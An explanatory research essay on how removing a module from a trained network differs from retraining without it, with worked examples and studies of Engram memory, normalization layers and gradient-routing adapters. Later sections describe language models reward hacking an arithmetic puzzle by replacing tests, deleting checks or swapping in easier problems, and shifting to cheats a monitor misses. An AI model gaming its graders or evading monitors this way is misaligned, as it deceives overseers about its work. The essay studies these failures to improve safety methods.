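Bypassing seems to divide the slope more sensibly only because the target is 4. Replacing either weight with 1 then removes half the slope, and the two reductions add up to 100%. With a target slope of 9, both weights end at 3 and each bypass removes 6 of the 9, so the two reductions add up to 133%. With a target of 1, both weights end at 1 and bypassing either changes nothing.

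The other replacements each cause different errors. If the inputs have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the module's average output is 4.

| Replacement for the module's output | Slope left | Mean squared change in the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 32 |
| Its mean, 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Its value on another input | 0 | 32 |
| The best constant, also 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Its own input (bypass) | 2 | 8 |

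The first four replacements do not depend on the current input x, so under each of them the output's slope in x is zero. The bypass passes on the module's input, which is 2x because k has already doubled x.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) explains that two of these methods can disagree because inserting a component's value from another input measures how much the component differs between the two inputs, while deleting it measures its absolute level on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is zero. If a component adds 5 to the output on both inputs, deleting it changes the output by 5 and swapping the values changes nothing. If it adds 3 on the first input and 0 on the second, then on the second input deleting it changes nothing and swapping in the first input's value changes the output by 3.

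Mean and resample ablation also preserve whatever information is constant across the chosen inputs and remove only what varies, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). This helps researchers who want to isolate one language task and ignore general grammar. But it would mislead a developer whose module pushes the model towards hostility on every prompt, because the module's average output still contains that push.

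No single replacement always does the least damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive for language models, so a stripped-down model had to keep more components to perform well. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that replacing activations with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with means. A simple precaution is to repeat an experiment with a second replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with mean ablation after using zeros.

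### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement is better justified than the others. They want to know the best performance a model could have achieved without a given component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can lower performance, of which only the first reflects what the component contributed. *Deletion* removes information about the current input that later components would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or in a way it never treated any input during training.

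For example, suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the classifier lacks that component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a tester instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

Li and Janson call a replacement a *total ablation* if it does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, but bypassing the module in the multiplying network does not. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that keeps the model's output as close as possible, on average, to that of the full model:

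a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on a random input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Since every total ablation deletes all of the component's information, Li and Janson attribute any gap beyond the optimal one to spoofing.

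In the multiplying network, the best constant is the mean, because the loss is a squared error and no nonlinear step follows the module. In a language model, the best constant can be far from the mean. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the gap from optimal ablation was 11% of the gap from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resample ablation. On their account, about nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation gap on this task was spoofing.

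The best constant has to be found separately for each task. Performance means closeness to the full model's outputs, so an ablation that corrected the model's mistakes would count as harmful. If a component normally conveys exact information, there may be no neutral value for it, and some spoofing remains even with the best constant. Finding the constant also takes a little training, which could bring into use a mechanism that the intact network did not rely on, though Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks.

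A network with the best constant is also not the one a developer deploys after deleting a module, but it can still serve as a stress test. Suppose a module is meant to hold a model's knowledge of virology, and a tester fits the constant on virology questions. If the score recovers, the kept weights were still enough to answer those questions without any information from the module, and the deletion had only disrupted them. Anyone with access to the deployed weights could add the same constant.

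### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a single scale. They had four language models with seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons had an unusually large influence. Giving them the values they had on the partner statement cut the model's margin between "true" and "false" by 53–57%.

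Let a be such a neuron's value on a statement, a′ its value on the partner, and h the value halfway between them. Replacing the neuron's value with v is then a dose of

λ(v) = 2(h − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its own value, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two, which does not bias the result toward either verdict.

Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. For the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −5, which moves the neuron far past its value on the false one. For the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. In both cases, the rest of the network receives a very strong signal for "false".

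Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose was as large as 5.1 for individual pairs whose two values lie close together. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 and changes little when the replacement value comes from a statement with the same verdict, and gives a dose near −1 when the verdict is opposite. The variance of the dose ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across the neurons studied.

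Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. They fitted a straight line to each component's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. The lines also predicted the contributions at the held-out doses of ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. The slope was negative for 52 components, so their support for the verdict rises as the neuron's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of this opposition, which exists before any ablation.

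Two studies of the same component could therefore disagree because they gave it different doses. The evidence comes from one task, with the verdict read at a single token, and from components chosen because their weights related to words such as "true" and "false". A removable module may also include many neurons in every layer. Deleting it would give each neuron its own dose, so one number cannot describe the deletion.

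The result still fits Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing. Under the straight-line rule, setting the neuron to any constant gives a later component the same signal from it for a true statement as for its false partner, so the component can no longer use the neuron to tell them apart. The choice of constant affects only how far the component's output shifts on both statements, and an extreme constant can shift it a long way.

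### A network that never ran without the module

Even if the tester uses the version that will be deployed, the result can be hard to interpret without *support*, which statisticians also call positivity. To compare two exposures among people with certain characteristics, researchers need some such people under each exposure. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from those that are impossible, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. The effect is undefined in the impossible cases. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* explains that where support is missing, an estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data and can mislead.

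A tester can run the ablated network as often as necessary, so the score Y(0, 1) can be measured accurately. But if the module was on at every training step, no update optimized the kept weights to work without it. A behaviour may then be absent from the ablated network because the network is damaged.

Suppose a network answers a question only when a certain signal is above zero. The kept weights contribute between 1 and 3 units of evidence to this signal. The module adds 10 on every input, and another kept weight has learned to subtract 10 to compensate. Deleting the module leaves the signal between −9 and −7, so the network answers nothing. Its score on virology questions falls to zero, although the module contained no virology. Its history and arithmetic scores fall to zero too, but a tester who looked only at virology would miss this and might think the deletion had worked perfectly.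 Replacing the module with a constant 10 would restore all the scores.

The clearest sign of damage is the loss of unrelated abilities, but the module may have learned those abilities itself, in which case their loss is the loss of general capacity described earlier. A fitted constant can help distinguish these cases. The constant carries no information about the input, so any ability it restores must have been available in the kept weights. If the ability does not return, either the module had learned it or no constant is neutral enough. Other signs of damage are garbled text, a prediction loss higher than uniform guessing would give, and scores that change greatly from one replacement to another.

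A network can enter an unfamiliar internal state without being damaged. Li and Janson point out that the values inside a network are so closely related that changing almost any one of them produces a combination that never occurred in training. This does no harm if later components would respond to the new value as they did to the old one. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) warn of their own ablations that "Ablation is not removal", because setting weights to zero shifts activations away from their usual range. Their method predicts how a model's outputs change under that shift, not how a model that never had the component would behave.

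### Training with the module off

Developers can provide the missing support by running some training steps with the module off, so that the kept weights also train in the configuration that will be deployed. SGTM, from *Beyond Data Filtering*, and GRAM do this, as does the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In that last paper, leaving out these steps reduced skill at the wanted task to near zero in two of six toy environments. McGrath and colleagues note that zero ablation usually puts a network outside its normal range unless it was trained with layers randomly switched off.

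The proportion of training steps with all modules off also matters. In the main experiment of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, all modules were off for about 80% of the general batches. Switching random modules on too often made the network worse at both general text and the specialist subjects it was meant to keep.

These steps help only if they use the same replacement as the eventual test. In the multiplying network, a step with m set to zero doesn't change k, because the output is zero whatever k is. A step that bypasses the module does change k. If training mixes ordinary and bypassed steps, the error disappears only when k = 4 and m = 1, so that k·m and k both equal 4. Even if only one step in a hundred bypasses the module, k and m first both approach 2, then drift slowly towards 4 and 1. During this drift, the gap from bypassing the module falls from 2 to 0.

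This remedy changes the quantity the developer wanted to measure. The ablation gap now describes a third network, whose kept weights differ from both K(1), from training with the module always on, and K(0), from training without it. Li and Janson raise this objection to training a model with dropout in order to interpret it. Zero ablation then accurately measures deletion, but dropout also trains the network to work with parts missing. This tends to spread the same computation over many components, making behaviours harder to localize.

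The change can go in either direction, depending on the data in the module-off steps. The following results are for the additive network after long training, with output (k + m)x, a target slope of 1 and equal learning rates.

| Module-off steps | k | m | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the same examples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On examples where the correct slope is 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

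In the second row, the kept weight has to produce the behaviour alone, so it learns all of it. In the last row, the module-off steps train the kept weight not to produce the behaviour, so the module has to supply it whenever it is on. The behaviour ends up entirely in the module, even though every ordinary step updated both weights. In a larger network, the same training might instead teach the kept weights both to produce the behaviour and to suppress it when the module is absent. The ablation gap would be the same, even though the kept weights had learned the behaviour.

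A developer who uses module-off steps therefore needs a control run of only those steps, on the same data and in the same order. If the control performs as well as the ablated network on the wanted task and shows as little of the unwanted behaviour, the steps with the module on added nothing measurable to the deployed model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* includes such a control in its arithmetic puzzle experiment, where the module-off steps came from a separate set of programming problems. Training on those problems alone did not teach the model to exploit the scoring, but it improved its puzzle solving only slightly.

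## When removing a module and retraining without it disagree

To compare removal with retraining, researchers need Y(0, 0) as well as the two scores from an ablation. Few groups have done the second training run needed to measure Y(0, 0), and some of those that did also made other changes to the network.

The word "ablation" can mean either procedure. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, notes that interpretability researchers use it to mean removing a module from a finished network, while in the tables of architecture papers it often means retraining without the module. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) also uses it for retraining. Here "ablation" always means removal without further training.

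### Blanking out pixels

The disagreement came up earlier in research on input features. Interpretability methods rank an image's pixels by their influence on a classifier's answer, and a common check is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure the drop in accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while classifiers trained on the damaged photographs from the start reached 63.53%.

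If we treat the missing pixels as the module, the ablation gap is 76 points and the total effect is 13. The remaining tenth of each photograph contained most of the information needed to classify it, but the first classifier had never trained on photographs with so many pixels missing.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset in which a model learns to use inputs it doesn't need. Each example has 16 inputs, all containing different amounts of a shared noise term. Only four also contain any of the quantity that determines the label. A linear model fitted to all 16 uses the twelve that don't to estimate the noise and subtract it. Blanking out those twelve after fitting disrupts the subtraction, so accuracy drops quickly. A model refitted without them can subtract the noise using the remaining four, with no loss of accuracy.

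### DeepSeek's Engram memory

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced a memory module for language models, named Engram. An ordinary network uses several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. Engram lets it look up such phrases in a table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the steps at each position in a text:

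1. The module takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as capitalized and lower-case forms.
2. Eight hash functions (fixed rules that turn any input into a row number) select table rows for each group of tokens. Two phrases may share a row under one rule, but seldom under all eight.
3. The module joins the vectors in those rows and compares them with what the network has computed so far. This gives a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
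4. The module transforms the vectors, multiplies them by the gate and adds the result to the network's running values.

The main model has 26.7 billion parameters. The memory accounts for 5.7 billion of them, and most of the rest belong to a mixture-of-experts network with 55 routed experts.

Cheng and colleagues suppressed the output of the Engram memory in the trained model and changed nothing else. The model kept 29–44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the supplied passage contains the answer. They conclude that Engram "acts as the primary repository for parametric knowledge". They also warn of a "training-inference inconsistency", because the network never trained with the memory's output suppressed. They therefore focus on these two kinds of test and put less weight on tasks that mix several abilities.

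The scoring exaggerates the contrast a little. A model that only guessed would keep about 30% of the original score on RACE, a reading test with four answer choices per question, but almost none of it on TriviaQA, a quiz that requires the exact answer.

The same paper reports results for an equally large network trained without Engram on the same data in the same order, and for a small network with neither memory nor experts. The next table compares both with the ablated model, whose scores are calculated from the share of the full model's performance it kept. C3 is a Chinese reading test.

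| | TriviaQA | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| With Engram | 50.7 | 63.6 |
| Engram switched off | about 14.7 | about 59.1 |
| Equal size, trained without Engram | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Small network, no Engram or experts | 33.0 | 57.7 |

Switching Engram off costs 36 points on TriviaQA. Training an equally large network without it costs 1.9. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the equal-size network scored 57.4 and the Engram model 60.4. (The paper's abstract puts this difference at 3.4 points, which is the figure its results table gives for a corrected version of the exam.)

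Removing Engram from the trained model hurts performance on TriviaQA eight times as much as on C3. Yet compared with an equal-size network trained without it, Engram improved C3 more than TriviaQA. Both gains are small, and a model with a larger memory scored only 61.8 on C3, so the order of the gains means little. But they give no sign that the memory matters mainly for facts.

The equal-size network only approximates Y(0, 0), because it uses the memory's parameters for 17 more experts. Comparing against it therefore tests whether a memory is a better use of parameters than experts are. Y(0, 0) itself is the missing score of the 55-expert network trained alone, with 21 billion parameters. It should be at least as high as the score of the small network, which activates as many parameters per token, and no higher than that of the 72-expert network. On TriviaQA, this puts Y(0, 0) between 33.0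 and 48.8, and the total effect between 1.9 and 17.7. The pure indirect effect is then between −18 and −34 points. So at least half of the ablation gap exists because the kept weights do worse without Engram than they would have done had they never trained with it.

At a smaller scale, Cheng and colleagues added a memory of 1.6 billion parameters to an otherwise unchanged network of 3 billion, which lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.768. This drop is a total effect, but they report no ablation of this model to compare it with.

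In their analysis of the large model, layer 5 of the network with Engram most resembled roughly layer 12 of the network without it. They infer that the memory relieves the early layers of piecing names and phrases together. If so, those layers have not learned to do this work and cannot take it over when the memory is turned off. Later layers then receive a garbled version of the name in a question, and may fail to produce a fact that they store. The low TriviaQA score could therefore mean either that the table held the facts or that it held only what the network needs to recognize names.

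The memory's training settings may also have enlarged the gap. Its vectors were trained with a learning rate five times higher and without weight decay, the usual steady shrinking of weights. In the two-weight network described earlier, a faster-learning module produced a larger ablation gap while the total effect stayed at zero.

### Engram in an image generator

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put the module into a network that generates an image one token at a time, as a 16 × 16 grid. The lookup uses the preceding image tokens instead of words.

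They measure quality by *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. To compute it, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a standard image classifier and records the values in one of its late layers. Each set is then summarized by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The estimate is too high when the sets are small. The same Engram model scores 4.89 on 10,000 images (FID-10K) and 2.43 on 50,000 (FID-50K), so FID-10K and FID-50K scores are not comparable.

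Holding the gate shut in the finished model ruined its images, raising FID-10K from 4.89 to 115.09. Yet a generator of equal size trained without Engram had an FID-50K of 2.02, better than the 2.43 of the model with Engram. Wang and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the parameters between the memory and the rest of the network, and the generator without Engram beat all of them.

Here too, the plain generator differs from Y(0, 0), because it is 768 values wide at each position and the kept part of the ablated model is 640 wide. The narrower network trained alone might score worse than 2.43, and the module's total effect would then be a small benefit. But that network would be unlikely to produce images as bad as those from the model with its gate shut.

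Holding the gate at a constant 0.10 gave an FID-10K of 4.49, slightly better than with the learned gate. Almost all of the damage therefore occurs between a tenth of full strength and zero, which means the kept weights depend on only a small contribution from the module.

The table's contents provide an even starker contrast. When Wang and colleagues overwrote the learned table with random numbers in the finished model, its predictions collapsed. The token that the intact model thought most likely fell to an average rank of about 1,300 out of 4,096. They also trained a model whose table held frozen random numbers from the start. Its FID-50K was 2.53, only 0.10 worse than with a learned table, and it did better on another common measure of image quality, the Inception Score. If the treatment is a learned table and its absence is a random one, the ablation gap is enormous and the total effect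 is close to nothing. (The gap is in token ranks and the total effect in FID, so one cannot subtract them.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having the extra pathway and little from what the table has learned. But the network could still be using the lookup in the frozen-noise test, even though it doesn't need the learned values. A fixed random vector identifies the group of tokens that selected it, and the layers that read the table could learn what each vector stood for. In a related test, the researchers looked up rows using tokens from a different image, and the predictions shifted by the same moderate amount whether that image was a good match or a deliberately bad one.

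### Blocks that share their work with a normalization layer

In Tian's study, the network trained without the module has the same architecture as the network left after ablation. The task is to label each of 4,096 positions along a chromosome with the population it descends from. The network is a stack of nine blocks that combine information from neighbouring positions, at a spacing that doubles from block to block. One block can reach 9 positions, and all nine can reach 2,049.

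The module consists of blocks two to nine. Each block adds its output to its input, so deleting a block is the same as bypassing it, as in GRAM. Tian also trained one-block networks from scratch with the same data and random seeds.

On sequences assembled from real human chromosomes, the full network labels 87.2% of positions correctly. Without its last eight blocks, it labels 58.0% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained with only one block reaches 85.4%. The ablation gap is therefore 29.2 points and the total effect is 1.8, a 16.1-fold difference. On simulated chromosomes, the figures are 35.1 and 4.2 points, an 8.3-fold difference. The pure indirect effect is −27.4 points on the real sequences and −30.9 on the simulated ones. The only missing result is for the transplanted network, Y(1, 0).

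One block does so well because of a *normalization layer*, which subtracts a mean from the network's internal values and divides them by their standard deviation. This network computes both over the whole sequence, so each position receives a little information about all the others. Ancestry comes in long runs, and most of these sequences have a single label throughout, so even a rough average over the sequence is enough to predict most of the labels.

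Tian argues that ablation gives the wrong answer because every block contains such a normalization layer. Removing the blocks also removes part of this sequence-wide path, and the resulting drop in accuracy is attributed to the blocks' long reach. As a control, Tian changed only the set of values over which the normalization layers average, then repeated both measurements on simulated chromosomes of one difficulty level. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

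| Normalization | Sequence-wide path at test | Cost by ablation | Cost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| At each position separately | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch (stored constants at test) | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance (along the sequence) | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group (along the sequence and across channels) | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

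The batch version averages along the sequence during training but uses fixed constants at test time, and it behaves like the versions with no path. Since nothing else differs between the rows, the path must cause the increase in the ratio from about 1.2 to more than 9.

However, removing the blocks lowers performance by 41–47 points whether or not the path exists. The path changes how well a one-block network can learn the task, which ablation does not measure. The surviving block keeps its own normalization layer, so it can still use a summary of the whole sequence. It had apparently not learned to label positions from that summary alone, because it had always trained with eight more blocks after it. Tian also describes the remaining weights as fitted to the old routing. The control does not separate this co-adaptation from the loss of the other normalization layers, but the nearly constant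 values in the ablation column suggest that co-adaptation accounts for much of the discrepancy.

Ablation also gave a misleading trend. Tian made the task harder by simulating populations that are more alike, and removed a smaller group of blocks. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest after ablation, but only from 97% to 90% after retraining without the blocks. A researcher with only the ablation results would conclude that the long-range blocks matter much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. These results come from three seeds per condition and apply to labels that come in long runs. When labels switch often, an average over the sequence reveals little, and training with the long-range blocks helps more.

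### Where the two measurements agree

In the first three rows of Tian's table, ablation and retraining give similar results even though all the blocks were trained together. A single block without the sequence-wide path receives input from too few positions to do the task, however it is trained. The remaining weights could not have learned the behaviour without the module, so training alongside it did not prevent them from learning it.

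The measurements also agree when the kept weights cannot adapt to the removed module. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built image generators from ensembles of about two dozen networks. Each network trains separately on about half of the data, and the ensemble averages their outputs. To remove an artist's influence, they drop every network that trained on that artist's work. The remaining networks never interacted with the dropped ones during training, so K(1) = K(0), as when a developer freezes the kept weights. However, removing a single artist means dropping half of the ensemble.

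Dai and Gifford checked their method against retraining on 384 small images. They trained an ensemble of 16 networks and, separately, 385 single networks, one on all the images and the rest with a different image left out each time. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they found the eight training images whose removal changed it most and the eight that looked most like it. The two lists overlapped for 272 pictures by ablation and 283 by retraining, against 159 expected by chance. The two methods gave similar counts, but this evidence is indirect because ablation used an ensemble and retraining used single networks.

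*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to keep facts out of the weights. The language model looks up names, dates and similar facts in an external database. The training loss excludes the retrieved facts, so memorizing them does not lower it. After the researchers deleted a set of facts from the database, a standard statistical test did not distinguish the model from a reference model trained without those facts.

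Engram itself can be used in a similar way. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports 2,000 edits to a model's factual knowledge, which changed 9,253 rows of its memory table. For each fact, the researchers then disabled the relevant changes, fewer than five rows on average. Of 5,850 prompts that had favoured the new answer, 5,228 no longer did. Disabling the same number of unrelated changes had no effect on any of the prompts. The original rows stayed active, so the comparison was with an unedited memory rather than with no memory. If the editing changed nothing outside the table, the result is also the total effect of those edits.

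### When a large gap goes with a small or opposite effect

If the ablation gap is large but the total effect is small, the kept weights must have been able to learn the behaviour from the same data, and the module must have prevented them from learning it in a form that works without the module. For example, one-block networks could label ancestry from a sequence average, and extra experts could learn most of the TriviaQA answers.

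Some memories supply knowledge that the rest of the network would not have learned without them. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) gave language models banks of extra parameters, from which a model fetches a small block that suits the topic of the text. They tested the models on the atomic numbers of the elements mentioned least in the training data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters answered 17% correctly, and adding memories about a tenth as large raised this to 83%. An ordinary network has trouble retaining such rare facts, so a memory can have a large total effect on how well they are recalled.

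The total effect has the opposite sign from the ablation gap when the module takes the place of a better solution that the rest of the network would have learned. Suppose a memory table memorizes sums before the kept weights have learned to add. On new sums, the full network might score 60% and the ablated one 20%, while a network trained without the table, which had to learn addition, scores 95%. The ablation gap is then 40 points and the total effect is −35 points. The image generator may be a mild case of this, but only a plain network 640 values wide could settle the question.

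### What the trained network uses

Retraining is the right method for finding out what a network needs to acquire an ability. Language models suddenly develop attention heads that copy repeated text at about the time they start to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. Researchers had suspected that learning from examples depends on copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a loss that ignored every token it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks whose answers cannot be copied from the prompt, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Removing the copying heads from a finished model could not have shown this, because the heads would already have had whatever effect they have on training.

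But retraining produces a different network, which may do the same job by other means. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. If two groups of pixels contain the same information, a classifier may rely on only one of them. Retraining without that group produces a classifier that uses the other, so accuracy does not fall, and one could wrongly conclude that the original classifier ignored the removed pixels.

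Tian likewise says that ablation and retraining "answer different questions", and recommends ablation where removing a component removes nothing else. Someone who already runs a model often needs to know what ablation measures. Cheng and colleagues point out that Engram's table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory while the rest of the model runs on a graphics processor. If the lookups failed and returned nothing, the model's TriviaQA score would drop from 50.7 to about 14.7, even though a network trained without Engram scores 48.8.

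## From a drop in behaviour to a claim that it was localized

A behaviour is localized in a module if its learned basis lies in the module and not in the kept weights. The usual argument for such a claim starts from the ablation gap, but it needs four premises:

1. The behaviour dropped when the developer removed the module.
2. The drop is specific to that behaviour and is not a sign of general damage.
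3. The kept weights do not hold the behaviour in a suppressed or recoverable form.
4. The module carries the behaviour, so attaching it to other weights brings the behaviour along.

A network can cleanly lose a behaviour when its module is removed and still store that behaviour in the remaining weights. It can also lose a behaviour that the module never stored, if the module only passed on a signal that other parts needed. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence.

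### Two adapters and a monitor with a blind spot

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* provides the fullest case to test them on. Its method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), adds two small adapters of equal size to every layer of a frozen language model. The RETAIN adapter is for wanted behaviour and stays in the deployed model, while the FORGET adapter is for unwanted behaviour and is removed. FORGET is therefore the module, and the kept weights are the frozen model plus RETAIN.

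In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. Given some integers and a target number, the model has to find an expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It returns both its solution and the code that tests the solution, and it earns full reward whenever the solution passes the test. This allows three main cheats. The model can replace the test with one that always passes, delete the check that each integer appears once, or substitute an easier problem. An automatic monitor flags every replaced test but misses the other cheats.

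| Answer | FORGET adapter | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, flagged | On | FORGET only, with a doubled update |
| Puzzle, not flagged | On | Both adapters |
| Separate programming problems (*anchor steps*) | Off | RETAIN only |

The monitor determines which weights change but does not alter the reward, so training does not favour cheats that it misses. The doubling makes up for the update that RETAIN does not receive. Without the doubling, flagged cheats would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

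Before ablation, the trained networks replaced the test on up to 38% of puzzles. After FORGET was removed, they cheated by any method on an average of 1.6% of puzzles across eight runs. The model they started from cheated on 4.7%.

### A drop that the monitor can see

A drop in measured cheating can mislead if the measurement misses some forms of cheating. The researchers also tried the standard remedy of subtracting reward for every flagged answer. The model stopped replacing the test, so the monitor had nothing left to flag, but it deleted the check on the integers in about 26% of puzzles. A developer who relied on the monitor would have picked this model over those trained with the other standard remedies. GRAFT's 1.6% doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers checked the answers with a separate, intact test and counted every form of cheating.

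The full count also shows that the ablation removed less than "reward hacking" in general. The unflagged cheats never became common during GRAFT training, even with FORGET attached. The researchers suggest that a model already earning full reward by replacing tests gains little from other cheats, so training does not reinforce the others. Neither adapter learned them, so routing cannot have moved them into the module. FORGET's presence changed the answers the model generated, and therefore the data it learned from. In reinforcement learning, a module can also shape the kept weights in this way.

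This influence may be larger than the ablation gap. A model trained on the same reward without any remedy replaced the test on most puzzles. If we use that model as a stand-in for Y(0, 0), the pure indirect effect is below −48 points, while the ablation gap is at most about 36 points. It is a rough stand-in because it was trained at a higher learning rate and without anchor steps, and two of its three runs collapsed.

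The drop in cheating also depends on which cheats the monitor catches. In one of six toy tasks for a much smaller model, answers to sums earned extra reward for containing words such as "indeed" or "actually". The original monitor caught only answers with "indeed", and GRAFT worked. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words, the ablated model cheated about 60% of the time. At the start of training, the swapped monitor would have caught only about a fifth of the cheats. In two other toy tasks, the swap did little harm, apparently because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheats.

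### Specific to what?

The ablated GRAFT network could still solve the puzzle. On a version that leaves no room for cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, so the drop in cheating was not caused by a broken network. In a control, both adapters learned from every answer before the researchers removed one. The resulting model was just as good at the puzzle but still cheated about 22% of the time. Deleting an adapter is therefore not enough to remove the cheating without routing first.

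That skill can depend on the anchor steps. Leaving them out ruined performance on some of the toy tasks but made no significant difference on Qwen3-8B.

The answer can also change with the prompt. The researchers tried five further prompt formats on other programming problems. In four of them, the rate of cheating with FORGET attached was within about two points of the starting model's, but removing FORGET lowered task performance by three to seven points. On those prompts, the module contributed useful skill and almost no cheating. FORGET is also trained on unflagged answers, so it can easily learn some of the wanted behaviour.

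*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tests specificity in a different setting. Its method, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), adds eight experts to every layer of a mixture-of-experts network that has already been trained. Each new expert starts as a copy of an original expert that the network uses more for dangerous text than for general text. The researchers weaken the originals, then train the network to send dangerous text to the copies and general text to the originals. They measure knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP-Bio, a test with four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%.

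On one network, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell by about one point in both cases. The number of experts removed therefore does not explain the drop in the WMDP-Bio score.

This control is a little easy to pass, because the new experts receive 65–76% of the routing weight on dangerous biology text and a random expert receives very little. Removing whichever experts process most biology text would probably hurt biology scores even if the facts were stored elsewhere. Deleting the original experts most active on that text would be a harder control to pass.

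The loss is also much broader than the hazardous knowledge the method targets, though it is specific to biology. After removal and a later cleanup step, Intern-S2's accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, while its accuracy on all other subjects fell by only 1.2 points. The same cleanup applied to the original network left biology and health at 85.8%, so most of the loss came from relocating and removing experts.

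### Asking the ablated model to cheat

A behaviour can be rare in ordinary use and still appear on request. The GRAFT researchers tested this by training Qwen3-32B to imitate records of other models working on programming tasks. Half of the records showed an agent cheating the grader. A fifth of the cheating records were labelled and updated only the FORGET adapter. Of the unlabelled records, a random 1% served as anchor steps and the rest updated both adapters.

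They then gave the model 99 new tasks whose graders had exploitable flaws. In a second round, they also prompted it to look for such flaws and pass without doing the intended work.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No training | under about 5% | about 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered records | under about 5% | about 30% |
| Both adapters trained on all records, one removed | under about 5% | about 80% |
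| GRAFT, FORGET removed | under about 5% | 0% |

In the third row, the premise that nothing recoverable remains clearly fails. On ordinary prompts, the model looks as honest as one that never saw a cheating record. When asked to cheat, it complies far more often than the untrained model, so the kept adapter had learned a good deal from the cheating records.

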